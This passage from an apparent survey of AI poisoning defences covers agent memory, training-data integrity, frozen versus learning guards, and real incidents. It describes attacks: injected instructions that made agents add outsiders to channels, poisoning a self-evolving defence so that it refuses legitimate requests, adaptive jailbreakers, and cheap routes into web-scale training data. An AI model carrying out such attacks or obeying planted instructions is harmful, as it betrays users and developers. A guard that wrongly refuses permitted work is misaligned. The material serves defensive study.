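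### Write barriers and source labels

*MemoryDojo* shows the need for such controls. In its tests, a single poisoned tool result could influence later sessions in all five memory systems. The poison could also spread when an agent acted on a bad memory and then saved a record of what it had done.

A write barrier keeps new material out of trusted memory until something other than the agent approves it. The design in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) puts untrusted text in a separate store of candidates. Only the software that runs the agent can promote a candidate, and only as a structured entry with little authority. "Meeting with Julia, Tuesday at 3" would fit such a format, but "forward every invoice to this address" would not. The paper accepts that the agent can no longer keep free-form notes that it can fully trust. A barrier could stop all poison by storing nothing, and *MemPoison*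 tests this extreme case as a control.

Source labels are less restrictive because the agent can still store and recall the material. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that judging a memory's reliability from its content is easy to exploit, since a confident-sounding falsehood earns high trust. It instead caps the trust at the level of the source:

$$\text{trust} = \min(\text{trust in source},\ \text{trust in content})$$

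If the source rates 0.2 and the text sounds 0.9 reliable, the memory gets 0.2.

The label also has to carry over when the agent rewrites a memory. If an agent reads three malicious web pages and saves a summary, a signature on the summary will be valid because the agent did write it. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) therefore records which older memories influenced each new one. The agent may recall a memory influenced by an untrusted one, but may not use it to justify a sensitive action, such as a payment. In the paper's simulation, signatures alone stopped one of three types of attack, and adding this record stopped all three.

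The system has to estimate influence, and the estimates weaken over long chains. If a first summary has an influence score of 0.9 and each further step multiplies the score by 0.7, the scores are

$$0.90,\quad 0.63,\quad 0.44,\quad 0.31,\quad 0.22$$

A system that ignored scores below 0.3 would lose track of the attacker's text at the fifth step. Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of at most 0.1 for chains of that length, though a lower threshold will presumably also restrict more harmless memories. Their main test used fixed attacks and no real language model. It shows that the rules work as designed, but not how well they would work against an attacker who tried to find the threshold.

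*SMSR* (2026) comes closer to a guarantee by adding a vote, as partition-and-voting defences do for training data. The agent answers several times, each time using a random sample of the memories it retrieved. If two of 20 memories are poisoned and each sample contains five, about 55% of samples contain no poison, so a majority of answers should be sound. With three poisoned memories, the share falls to 40% and the guarantee no longer holds.

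### Undoing a poisoned memory

Labels also help with cleaning up a poisoned memory. *memorywire* (2026) compared seven ways of doing this. Deleting everything from untrusted sources did best, with a recovery score of 0.64. Detectors that search for suspicious content scored 0.036, about the same as doing nothing, because they look for signs of injection and leaked passwords and miss plausible false statements. No automatic method could remove a harmful instruction embedded in a genuine memory from a trusted source without also destroying the genuine part. *memorywire* sets such entries aside for a person to review.

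Repair often damages good memories too. In *MemSecBench* (2026), agents removed the poison in 86.3% of successfully poisoned cases but preserved the harmless memories in only 62.5%. Restoring an earlier version of the memory avoids having to find each bad entry, but *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that summaries, search indexes and copies can retain the poison and bring it back.

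Rollback also depends on knowing when the attack began. In *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, Ge (2026) found that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, kept its logs in a folder that a compromised agent could overwrite. An append-only log outside the agent's control would prevent this.

### Protecting the training process

Much of the work on securing AI models aims to stop thieves from copying their weights. Banerjee, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, argues that tampering deserves attention too, since someone who alters a model can affect everyone who uses it, while a thief gets a copy. Banerjee also argues that no framework for preventing tampering matches the one that RAND, a US research institute, produced for theft. Banerjee imagines a poisoned coding model that goes unnoticed for nine months, leaving companies unable to tell which of their code is safe, but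 doubts that such a broad backdoor would escape testing. A narrower one would be harder to find but affect fewer systems. The argument for giving tampering equal attention doesn't depend on this extreme example, because keeping outsiders away from the weights doesn't stop poison that arrives in public data.

The basic tool against tampering is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of a file. For a dataset published as a list of web addresses, a hash of each page would reveal whether a domain's new owner had replaced its content. Developers can also record hashes of the data, code and checkpoint at every stage of training and sign them with a secret key. Banerjee also recommends regularly checking the deployed weights against a reference hash, because an attacker with access to the servers could swap in a different model and bypass every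 check on the data.

A valid signature proves who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file is harmless. If a developer collects a poisoned web page and then signs the dataset, the signature will still be valid.

Two further measures guard against insiders. Separation of duties prevents any one person from both changing the training data or code and approving the change. Reproducible runs let a second team repeat part of the training from a saved checkpoint and check the result against the original. If a run has 1,000 saved intervals and the team repeats 50 at random, it has a 5% chance of catching tampering confined to one interval and about a 96% chance if the tampering affects 60. Exact repetition is difficult on large clusters because small differences in the order of calculations change the rounding. Repeating the training also cannot expose poison that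 was in the data from the start, since a matching result shows only that the recorded data produced the recorded model.

A reliable record of the data could also help with that problem. Banerjee suggests running the entire training set through the finished model and watching for bad behaviour. If the poisoned examples contain the trigger, this would set off the backdoor without anyone having to guess the trigger. The check would be expensive, and the developer would need some idea of what bad behaviour to look for.

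### Learning from a world nobody can vouch for

The main objection to isolation is that nearly everything worth learning comes from untrusted sources. A shopping agent that never learns from shops' websites won't know their prices, and a support agent that ignores customers can't find out what confuses them.

A reasonable compromise for memory is to let untrusted material inform the agent without letting that material authorize actions. Under Ouyang and Hou's rules, the shopping agent could remember a price from a website but could not make a payment because a website told it to. Users can also vouch for a source. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, a user who approves an email containing ten tasks doesn't have to approve each action separately. But a false price can still lead to a bad purchase, and a user can vouch for a malicious email by mistake.

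The compromise doesn't work for an agent that learns by changing its parameters. A memory can keep a label showing its source, but training leaves no label in the parameters to show which source a behaviour came from. The removable block in gradient routing is the closest thing to one. Without something like it, the developer has to decide before training whether to trust the data.

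## Tests of guards that learn little or nothing

An agent that learns from untrusted people and websites will sometimes learn something harmful. A developer can accept this and limit the damage with a guard that doesn't learn from them. Suppose a purchasing agent learns which suppliers are reliable, while a guard written in ordinary code holds back any payment above £1,000 to a supplier that no manager has approved. An attacker could spend months building a good record for a fake supplier until the agent rated it reliable. The guard doesn't use that record, so this preparation has no effect on it. CaMeL's policy checks work the same way, and a player who commits not to adapt in a repeated game gets similar protection.

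A frozen guard is also easier to test. The results of a test before release remain valid as long as the guard and the kind of input it receives stay the same. A company would have to retest a learning guard every time it learned something.

Freezing a guard protects it only from what an attacker could teach it while it is in use. If the guard is a neural network, an attacker may already have poisoned its training. A fixed rule covers only the harms its designers thought of.

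### Learning as a target in military designs

The case for letting a guard learn is strongest where attacks change quickly and no expert is available. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2018) describes a NATO group's design for software agents that would fight malware on the computers of vehicles and drones, often without contact with human specialists. Kott, Théron and colleagues want these agents to learn on their own because enemy malware evolves rapidly. *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense of the Future Army Networks* (Kott, 2018) adds that the agents would have to learn in real time from a few observations, some of which the enemy may have staged.

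The NATO design offers three ways to handle learning during a mission. The agent can learn nothing and rely on what its developers loaded beforehand. It can record what it sees for later analysis without changing its behaviour. Or it can learn fully, in which case even its goals may change. The section describing these options justifies them by the vehicle's limited computing power, not by security.

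In an appendix, Kott and colleagues do treat learning as a target. They warn that observations may be intentionally misleading and that a compromised agent could share information that makes other agents more vulnerable. They recommend that a command unit compare reports from several sources, and say that trusted learning needs new techniques. Recording observations without learning from them would already help, because analysts could examine a staged observation before it changed any agent's behaviour. Kott and colleagues also note that training changes an agent, so its developers need new ways to certify it.

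### A frozen library against one that keeps learning

Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, compared the two approaches directly. Their defence keeps a library of security rules for an agent whose parameters never change:

1. Before each task, the system picks the three most relevant rules, along with the more general rules that cover them, and adds them to the agent's instructions.
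2. The agent carries out the task.
3. A language model acting as judge reads the full record and decides whether the agent did anything harmful.
4. If it did, the system writes a new rule that states when it applies, what to look for and how to respond.

In the main comparison, the automated attacker X-Teaming tried to get an agent to comply with harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, rewording each request based on the agent's answers. Le and colleagues froze one library after the first 100 requests and let another keep learning. They compared performance on harmless tasks separately, with a different model and the AgentHarm benchmark, so the two columns below describe different libraries.

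| Library | Attack success (GLM-5.2, HarmBench) | Score on harmless tasks (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AgentHarm) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 66.9% |
| Frozen | 13.4% | 64.7% |
| Kept learning | 9.4% | 63.1% |

The frozen library provided 10 of the 14 percentage points of protection. The percentages match a fall from 75 successful attacks out of 320 to 43 with the frozen library and 30 with continued learning. These results come from one run, and chance could account for part of the difference. The test also favoured the frozen library, because the attacker used the same method before and after the freeze.

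On harmless tasks, the library that kept learning did slightly worse than the frozen one. Some of these tasks have a legitimate goal but include a step that looks harmful by itself, such as paying an investigator through a dark-web service. The judge marked them as harmful, and the resulting rules blocked similar legitimate tasks.

### Teaching the defence to refuse

An attacker can cause the same kind of mistake on purpose. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* tested this on the system that Le and colleagues had released, using an agent in AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace. The released AgentDojo tests used the benchmark's answer key to determine which episodes were harmful. A deployed system would have no such key, so the paper used the judge's decisions instead.

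The attacker hid an instruction in content that the agent would read, telling it to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent obeyed, and the judge correctly marked the episode as harmful. The system often responded by writing a rule against adding anyone to channels, when it should have learned to ignore such instructions in untrusted content.

The researchers ran the experiment ten times with Nemotron, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and gave the agent five legitimate requests to add or invite people in each run. With a clean library, which had also learned from one ordinary injection, the agent completed all 50 requests. After the single extra episode, it completed 18 of the 50 and refused at least one in every run. It still completed every unrelated task, and the original attack failed in all 60 attempts.

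In a second batch of ten runs, the agent completed 52% of the legitimate requests, compared with 36% in the first, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but every run was again affected. Further poisoned episodes did not make the rule broader. The agent's success rate recovered to between 60% and 65% when it went on to ordinary work, but the system never deleted the rule, and requests to add several people at once were still affected.

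The attack works only if the agent obeys the hidden instruction, because otherwise there is no harmful episode to learn from. Nemotron obeyed in 15 of 16 tests and gpt-oss-120b in 13 of 16. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 never obeyed in 16 tests each, and neither did DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in a separate set of 16. The injections tested therefore failed on these three models, though an attacker who adapted the wording might do better.

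The researchers also tried five more direct ways to corrupt the defence, and all of them failed:

| Attempt | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Get the attacker's instruction copied into a rule | The system wrote a general defensive rule instead of copying the text |
| Bury a useful rule under many others | The system picks rules by relevance, so it still found the useful one |
| Add related rules in the hope that the system would merge them into an unsafe one | The system kept or strengthened the protection |
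| Plant false evidence of harmful actions | The judge looked at what the agent had done, and none of ten fakes fooled it |
| Split a harmful action into steps that look harmless | The judge recognised the combined harm in all three cases |

One likely reason for this pattern is that the library contains rules about what to check and refuse. A bad rule of that kind usually makes the agent refuse too much, and there are few ways it could let an attack through. Some of these tests were very small, though, so a more persistent attacker might still find one.

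The defence's own mistakes can also poison it, without an attacker. In controlled tests, the judge sometimes marked legitimate but sensitive actions as harmful, such as adding a colleague to a channel or summarising a restricted channel for someone entitled to read it. Each mistake can produce another restrictive rule. The researchers did not measure how often this happens.

### Rules that include what to allow

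They tried two remedies. The first was to show the system a similar legitimate request alongside the harmful episode when it wrote the rule. The second was to test each new rule before saving it. A language model generates eight legitimate requests of the same kind, and the system checks whether the rule would block them. A separate check looks for rules that forbid an action regardless of who asked for it. If a rule is too broad, the system rewrites it up to twice and makes sure it still detects the original attack.

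The table shows the share of legitimate requests that the poisoned agents completed. Clean agents completed all of them.

| Agent | No remedy | Similar legitimate example | Test before saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 52% | 82% | 88% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44% | 72% | 60% |

The original attack stayed blocked throughout. Neither remedy was better for both agents, but the test before saving doesn't require a person to choose an example. In the Nemotron runs, that test left 15 rules unchanged, narrowed nine and failed to narrow one. Some of the remaining refusals occurred even though the rule correctly allowed the request, so better rules alone would not have prevented them all.

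The idea of pairing harmful and legitimate examples comes from *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Each entry in the guard's memory describes both an attack and a similar harmless request that the guard should allow. Choi and colleagues also compared frozen and learning versions of the guard, using a harder test than Le and colleagues used. They built the memory from five attack methods, then tested the guard on a new one. A reviewer model gave the learning version feedback on its mistakes after each decision.

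They did this for six attack methods on two benchmarks. Learning improved the guard's overall score in 11 of the 12 tests, but false refusals also rose in 11:

| Unseen attack | Attack success, frozen | Attack success, learning | False refusals, frozen | False refusals, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive rewording, chat | 46.6% | 27.0% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| Persuasive rewording, agents | 73.9% | 34.5% | 5.1% | 17.0% |
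| Disguised spelling, chat | 15.0% | 0.7% | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| Disguised spelling, agents | 33.0% | 6.5% | 8.0% | 17.6% |

These results are the best evidence for letting a guard learn. The frozen guard let through nearly three quarters of the harmful agent tasks when they were reworded persuasively. The learning guard still let through a third, and it refused about one harmless task in six.

Poisoning this memory also caused more false refusals than security failures. When an attacker controlled the feedback and poisoned 20% of the entries, attack success rose from 2.1% to 2.5%, while false refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. When the attacker could write entries directly into the memory, false refusals reached 32.1%. Choi and colleagues did not test an attacker who also knew the guard's instructions. Such an attacker might target the descriptions of what to allow, which a library that contains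 only prohibitions doesn't have.

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that poisoning 1% of the data used to retrain a safety classifier could make it block nearly all harmless requests of a chosen kind or miss most attacks that contained a trigger.

### A fixed target can be studied at leisure

An attacker has unlimited time to look for weaknesses in a guard that never changes. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They attacked KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, by training an opponent in games against a frozen copy of it. The opponent could query the copy's neural network but not see its parameters.

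The first opponent that Wang and colleagues trained won by tricking KataGo into ending the game too early, but only when KataGo searched ahead little or not at all. They added a fixed rule that prevented this and trained a new opponent, which lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captured the ring. The new opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, though even amateurs could beat it. Training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Human experts learned the ring trick and used it against several other superhuman programs.

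Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had added positions from known attacks to its training. Tseng and colleagues themselves ran nine rounds in which an attacker and the program took turns to train against each other, and built a new program with a different kind of neural network. They then trained new attackers against frozen copies of each:

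| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Positions the program examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known attacks | 91% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 |
| Different network | 78% | 65,536 |

Searching more positions helped in some cases. When the program from the nine rounds examined 4,096 positions per move, that attacker won only 4% of games. But the final attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% when the program examined 65,536 positions per move.

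In the nine rounds, the program soon learned to beat each known attacker in more than 95% of games, and training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as the defence. But small variations on the same attack, which a human player would handle easily, defeated the program again. Tseng and colleagues suggested defences that update while the attacker is still searching, but did not test any.

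Guards for language models have the same weakness. Le and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, cut the success rate of plainly worded harmful requests from 25.9% to 2.8%. It cut the success rate of AutoDAN-Turbo, an attacker that learns from each failure, only from 98.0% to 97.9%. The median number of attempts AutoDAN-Turbo needed rose from three to four.

These results are stronger evidence against frozen neural networks than against simple rules. KataGo's network has so many parameters that nobody knew of the weakness until an attacker found it. A rule that holds back payments to unapproved suppliers also has gaps, such as an approved supplier who turns dishonest, but people can identify them in advance. The Go attackers could also play as many games as they liked against an exact copy of KataGo. A company can keep its guard private and limit queries, though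 AutoDAN-Turbo also worked within a fixed limit.

### When the model beneath the guard changes

A frozen guard can also stop working properly without any attack. Some guards are probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity instead of its text. A probe gives each prompt a score and flags it if the score reaches a threshold *T*. If harmless prompts have scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the scores follow a bell curve, the share of false alarms is

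$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{T-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean flags 1% of harmless prompts. If an update to the language model raises every score by one standard deviation, the same threshold flags about 9%. If the update lowers every score by that much, the threshold flags only 0.04%, and it misses more harmful prompts too.

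Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this on public language models. They set each probe to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated version and left the probe unchanged. False alarms at least doubled in eight of a first set of nine tests, which mostly used updates that turned a raw model into one that follows instructions. In the worst case, the false alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

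In a second set of nine cases, where nearly all the models already followed instructions, false alarms at least doubled in two. In a third, the share of harmful prompts the guard detected fell from 73.8% to 36.5% after an update from one version of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model to the next.

A developer could easily miss this, because the usual check is whether harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones, and moving all the scores together doesn't change their order. The standard measure of this ranking, where 1 is perfect, changed by at most 0.0058 in all 18 tests. Shire and Kim's alternative recalculates μ and σ from stored harmless prompts after the update and gives a warning if the estimated false-alarm rate has doubled or halved. On the first set of models, across many layers, it caught 91.8% of the damaging changes, compared with 1.9% for a rule based on ranking.

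The developer can fix this simply by running the stored harmless prompts through the new model and setting a new threshold. In the first set, this brought the false-alarm rate back to within 4% of its target. But it also gives attackers a reason to tamper with the stored prompts. With 1,000 stored prompts and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score, so an attacker who replaces ten of them with high-scoring harmful prompts can raise the threshold into the range of harmful prompts' scores. After such replacements in Shire and Kim's tests, the guard flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

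A guard that reads only text avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the model's internal activity. It still needs new tests if users start sending different kinds of text.

### Slow and tested updates

A guard's learning can be restricted without being frozen entirely. In the NATO option, for example, the guard records without acting, and people decide what it should learn from the records. Until they do, it remains exposed to a new attack.

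Choi and colleagues tried giving unreviewed entries less weight. Their guard ranks each memory by its similarity to the request, from 0 to 1, times a weight, and reads only the highest-ranked ones. With a weight of 0.1 for unreviewed entries, false refusals at the highest dose of poison fell from 32.1% to 10.8%, the level without poison. The arithmetic shows why this worked so well. Their similarity score is

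$$s=\frac{1+\cos\theta}{2}$$

where θ is the angle between the numerical representations of the two texts. A reviewed entry on an unrelated subject, at a right angle to the request, still scores 0.5, while an unreviewed entry that matches perfectly scores only 0.1. The guard therefore almost never reads an unreviewed entry while it has enough reviewed ones, and in the tests it never read a poisoned one. In practice this setting is close to a quarantine, so the guard also learns nothing from honest new entries until someone reviews them.

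A developer could also keep the guard frozen between scheduled updates. Before each update, the new version would have to block a stored set of old attacks and allow a stored set of legitimate requests, including sensitive ones such as adding a colleague to a private channel. If the guard were a probe, the developer would also run these tests whenever the language model changed. If an update caused trouble, the developer could restore the previous version. In the test by Le and colleagues, such a guard would probably have let through 9.4% to 13.4% of attacks, depending on how often it was updated.

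A patient attacker can still shift a slow-learning guard step by step, so the developer should run the same stored tests on every version as well as comparing it with the previous one. Shire and Kim's poisoned prompts show that the developer also has to protect those tests from tampering.

A small test can also miss a bad rule. If a rule blocks 20% of legitimate requests, eight legitimate requests chosen at random have about a 17% chance (0.8⁸) of all passing. With 20 requests, the chance falls to about 1%. But if the rule blocks only one unusual kind of request, even a very large test will miss the problem unless it includes a request of that kind.

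## Attacks seen on deployed systems, and what surveys say of preparedness

Google's Elie Bursztein also recommends stored tests of this kind for spam filters, after watching spammers try to retrain Gmail's. These attempts are among the few attacks on a learning product that an employee of its maker has described in public. In most other reported cases, the attackers reached something near the learner, such as a search engine or a programmer's tools.

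### Users who teach a product the wrong thing

Gmail's spam filter learns when users report that a message is not spam. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes how some of the most advanced spammer groups exploit this by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not report whether more spam got through or what share of the feedback the spammers controlled, so it is hard to say how close they came to the 1% that was enough in the SpamBayes experiment by Nelson and colleagues.

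Bursztein also recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute. If a spammer has 1,000 accounts that each report 1,000 messages, a cap of five per account cuts the poisoned examples from a million to 5,000. The spammer can respond by buying more accounts on underground forums. Defenders can also run the new filter silently beside the old one on the same traffic and see how much their results differ.

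Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a more famous case, but the evidence that it was poisoned is weaker. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and, according to *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025), shut it down after 16 hours because it was posting offensive tweets. In eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a Microsoft spokesperson blames a coordinated effort by some users "to abuse Tay's commenting skills". At first Tay repeated what users wrote, which requires no learning, and later it produced offensive posts of its own. These suggest that it had learned from its conversations, but the spokesperson doesn't say what Tay had stored or how.

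### What $60 could buy

To poison a model during pretraining, an outsider first has to get material into the dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured what it would cost to do this by buying expired domains listed in ten datasets, mostly of images. The table shows six of the datasets they checked, including one that came out after the first version of their paper:

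| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Images an attacker could control for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 0.24% | at least 0.02% |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. In a simulated attack on a model trained on that dataset, altering 1,000 images made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time. The attacker could not change the captions, so Carlini and colleagues had to find images whose captions already suited the attack, on domains costing up to $1,000 in total.

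They also checked whether anyone still downloads these datasets. They bought six expired domains from each one and logged the requests without serving any images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because developers train on periodic snapshots of it. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit that is live when a snapshot is taken stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict that moment to within about half an hour. They estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles and a median of 8.2% in the other languages they studied. These estimates ignore the bans and rate limits that an attacker would soon face, and the researchers made no edits to test them.

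They then looked for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison a dataset. In CC-3M, one domain had a new owner and different images, but the owner was only showing advertisements. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M either, though they could inspect only a sample of the altered domains there. Most claims that poisoning is rare rest on the absence of reports. This study actively searched for it, but covered only one poisoning method and two datasets.

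After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of the ten datasets, the maintainers of six added a cryptographic hash of each image. The most popular download tool gained an option to check the hashes. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no hashes.

One reason may be the amount of data that would be lost. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. Websites often resize or re-encode their pictures, so a strict check would discard more than 60% of the images still available. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day to include trusted editors' corrections. They notified Wikipedia, whose staff acknowledged the problem.

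### Comments as a way into the training data

Hashes can't protect a fresh crawl of the open web, because there is no trusted original to compare it with. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates how much text an attacker could get into such a crawl just by posting comments on other people's pages. It multiplies three probabilities: that a page has comments, that the comment text survives extraction from the page, and that the page passes the quality filters.

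$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

An attacker who tried every page in the crawl would therefore get a comment into about 0.13% of the documents, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of one modern corpus. To place 250 poisoned documents, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, of which about 6,500 would have comments. Programmatic advertisements also let outsiders put text on many sites, but they would not work because crawlers don't save their text.

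The 250 documents that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments averaged 1,680 tokens, though, while the comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens. Supplying as many tokens would take about 8,400 surviving comments, which means posting over 200,000. The researchers also ran the test offline, by replacing comments already on the pages. Those comments had got past each site's spam filter and moderators, and an attacker's might not.

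To measure the effect on a model, they trained small models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Airbus over Boeing or the reverse. The models picked up the bias. Clean instruction training then removed more of it from the larger models. The model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, and the one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Among the poisoned command-line agents, by contrast, larger models were more vulnerable. A possible reason is that the agents' backdoor needed a trigger that did not appear in the clean training, while a general bias affects ordinary answers, which training can correct.

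### Propaganda sites and chatbots

The best-known claim of large-scale poisoning concerns Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites that published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), of the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. They argue that the network writes more for AI systems than for human readers, and quote John Mark Dougan, a Moscow-based propagandist who told Russian officials that pushing such narratives could "change worldwide AI". According to United24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, NewsGuard's audit used 15 false narratives, and seven of the ten chatbots cited specific Pravda articles.

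Others call this tactic "grooming" chatbots. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested the idea with 13 questions based on Kremlin-linked claims. They asked four chatbots each question four times from each of two countries, collecting 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), but only four of those used the sites to support the claim.

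All 34 came from narrow questions about details that mainstream media had not covered, such as particular claims about biological laboratories. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the usual cause is a data void, a topic on which little reliable information exists, so the chatbot's search returns whatever is available.

The difference between 33% and 5% is largely due to the questions. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Another NewsGuard audit shows how much the choice of prompts can matter. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the audit asked chatbots about each of 19 narratives in three ways: neutrally, in a way that assumed the claim was true, and as someone openly trying to produce disinformation.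 The chatbots repeated the claims 31.75% of the time. A chatbot that debunked every claim in the first two cases and repeated every claim in the third would have scored 33%.

The smaller figure is also limited, because it rests on 13 English questions asked on a single day in April 2025. Data voids also do not rule out a deliberate campaign. Alyukov and colleagues expected successful grooming to affect answers to all kinds of questions, but flooding the web should work best on topics nobody else has written about. They acknowledge that someone may create a data void on purpose.

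Neither audit can show whether the chatbots had learned anything from Pravda, because the chatbots can search the web. If a chatbot repeats a page it has just found, its parameters haven't changed, and the problem ends once the page is gone. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who published a false article about reporters who excel at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated it within 24 hours. That is far too soon for a new round of pretraining, so they almost certainly found the article through live search, despite the title's reference to training data. A better way to test for grooming would be to switch search off and compare models trained before and after the network's articles appeared.

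The articles can reach training data, for example through Wikipedia, which most developers train on. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia contributors have cited Pravda sites as sources. As a precaution, *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) removed the network's sites and other domains under EU sanctions from its training data, and filtered Russian-language text by topic.

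A list of banned domains, however, will miss a lot of propaganda. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), trained coders labelled 2,183 search results in nine languages by whether they supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist missed most of the results that did, because mainstream sites carried such narratives too. The best language model did better, scoring 0.73 on a scale where 1 means finding every such result without false alarms. Smaller models often misclassified articles about a narrative as endorsing it.

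### Activists who want to damage AI

Some people now openly try to poison AI. In January 2026 a project called Poison Fountain began urging website owners to feed AI companies' crawlers an endless supply of faulty code and text. Its stated aim is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). Other activists run tarpits, which trap crawlers in a maze of generated pages, mainly to waste their time.

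Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, followed this material from the activists' servers towards the training data. They collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain and checked 322 by hand. About two thirds contained a real defect, such as broken logic or an invented fact. They then ran the output through the public filters that developers use to build training sets. This table shows how much of the text passed:

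| Text | FineWeb filter | C4 filter | DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Nepenthes, a tarpit, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |

The filters evidently select pages by their form, not their correctness. Much of Poison Fountain's text looks like technical documentation, and one filter removed it for that reason, but removed even more of the genuine documentation. A standard filter for code passed 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of real code from GitHub. Asking a language model to find the errors did not solve the problem either, since agreement between six models and the human checkers was poor to moderate.

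Very little of this material appears to have reached a training set. In the first half of 2026, Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many training sets, stored 564 distinct documents from three of the activists' sites, only 14 of them from Poison Fountain. All three sites belonged to the tools' developers, and the one independent Poison Fountain site that was checked did not appear in the archive. Zhang and colleagues, who ran that check, also searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a released training set, and found one page from a tarpit. The code would also need another route into the training set behind the code filter, because that set comes from public repositories and not from web pages.

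Nobody has measured Poison Fountain's effect on a model. Zhang and colleagues did not train one, which they list as a limitation. There is also reason to doubt that its text would work like a backdoor, even in larger amounts. In the 250-document experiment, every poisoned document taught the same response to the same trigger. Poison Fountain generates new text for each request, so its errors vary and may largely cancel out. Carlini and colleagues note that modern networks tolerate a lot of random noise in their training labels.

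Artists have used a similar tactic for longer. The best-known tool, Nightshade, makes small changes to pictures that are meant to mislead image generators. It was downloaded 250,000 times in its first five days in 2024. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which fewer than 100 such pictures corrupted a model's response to one prompt. They also cite later work that weakened this type of protection with simple steps such as enlarging the image.

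Activists have manipulated an AI search summary. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that members of a Reddit group coordinated posts falsely announcing that Donald Trump had died of rabies in June 2026. For a while, the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated this to users who asked. The error has since disappeared, though errors are easier to remove from a search summary than from a trained model. Reddit took no action against the group because it considered the posts satire.

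### A worm in the programmers' tools

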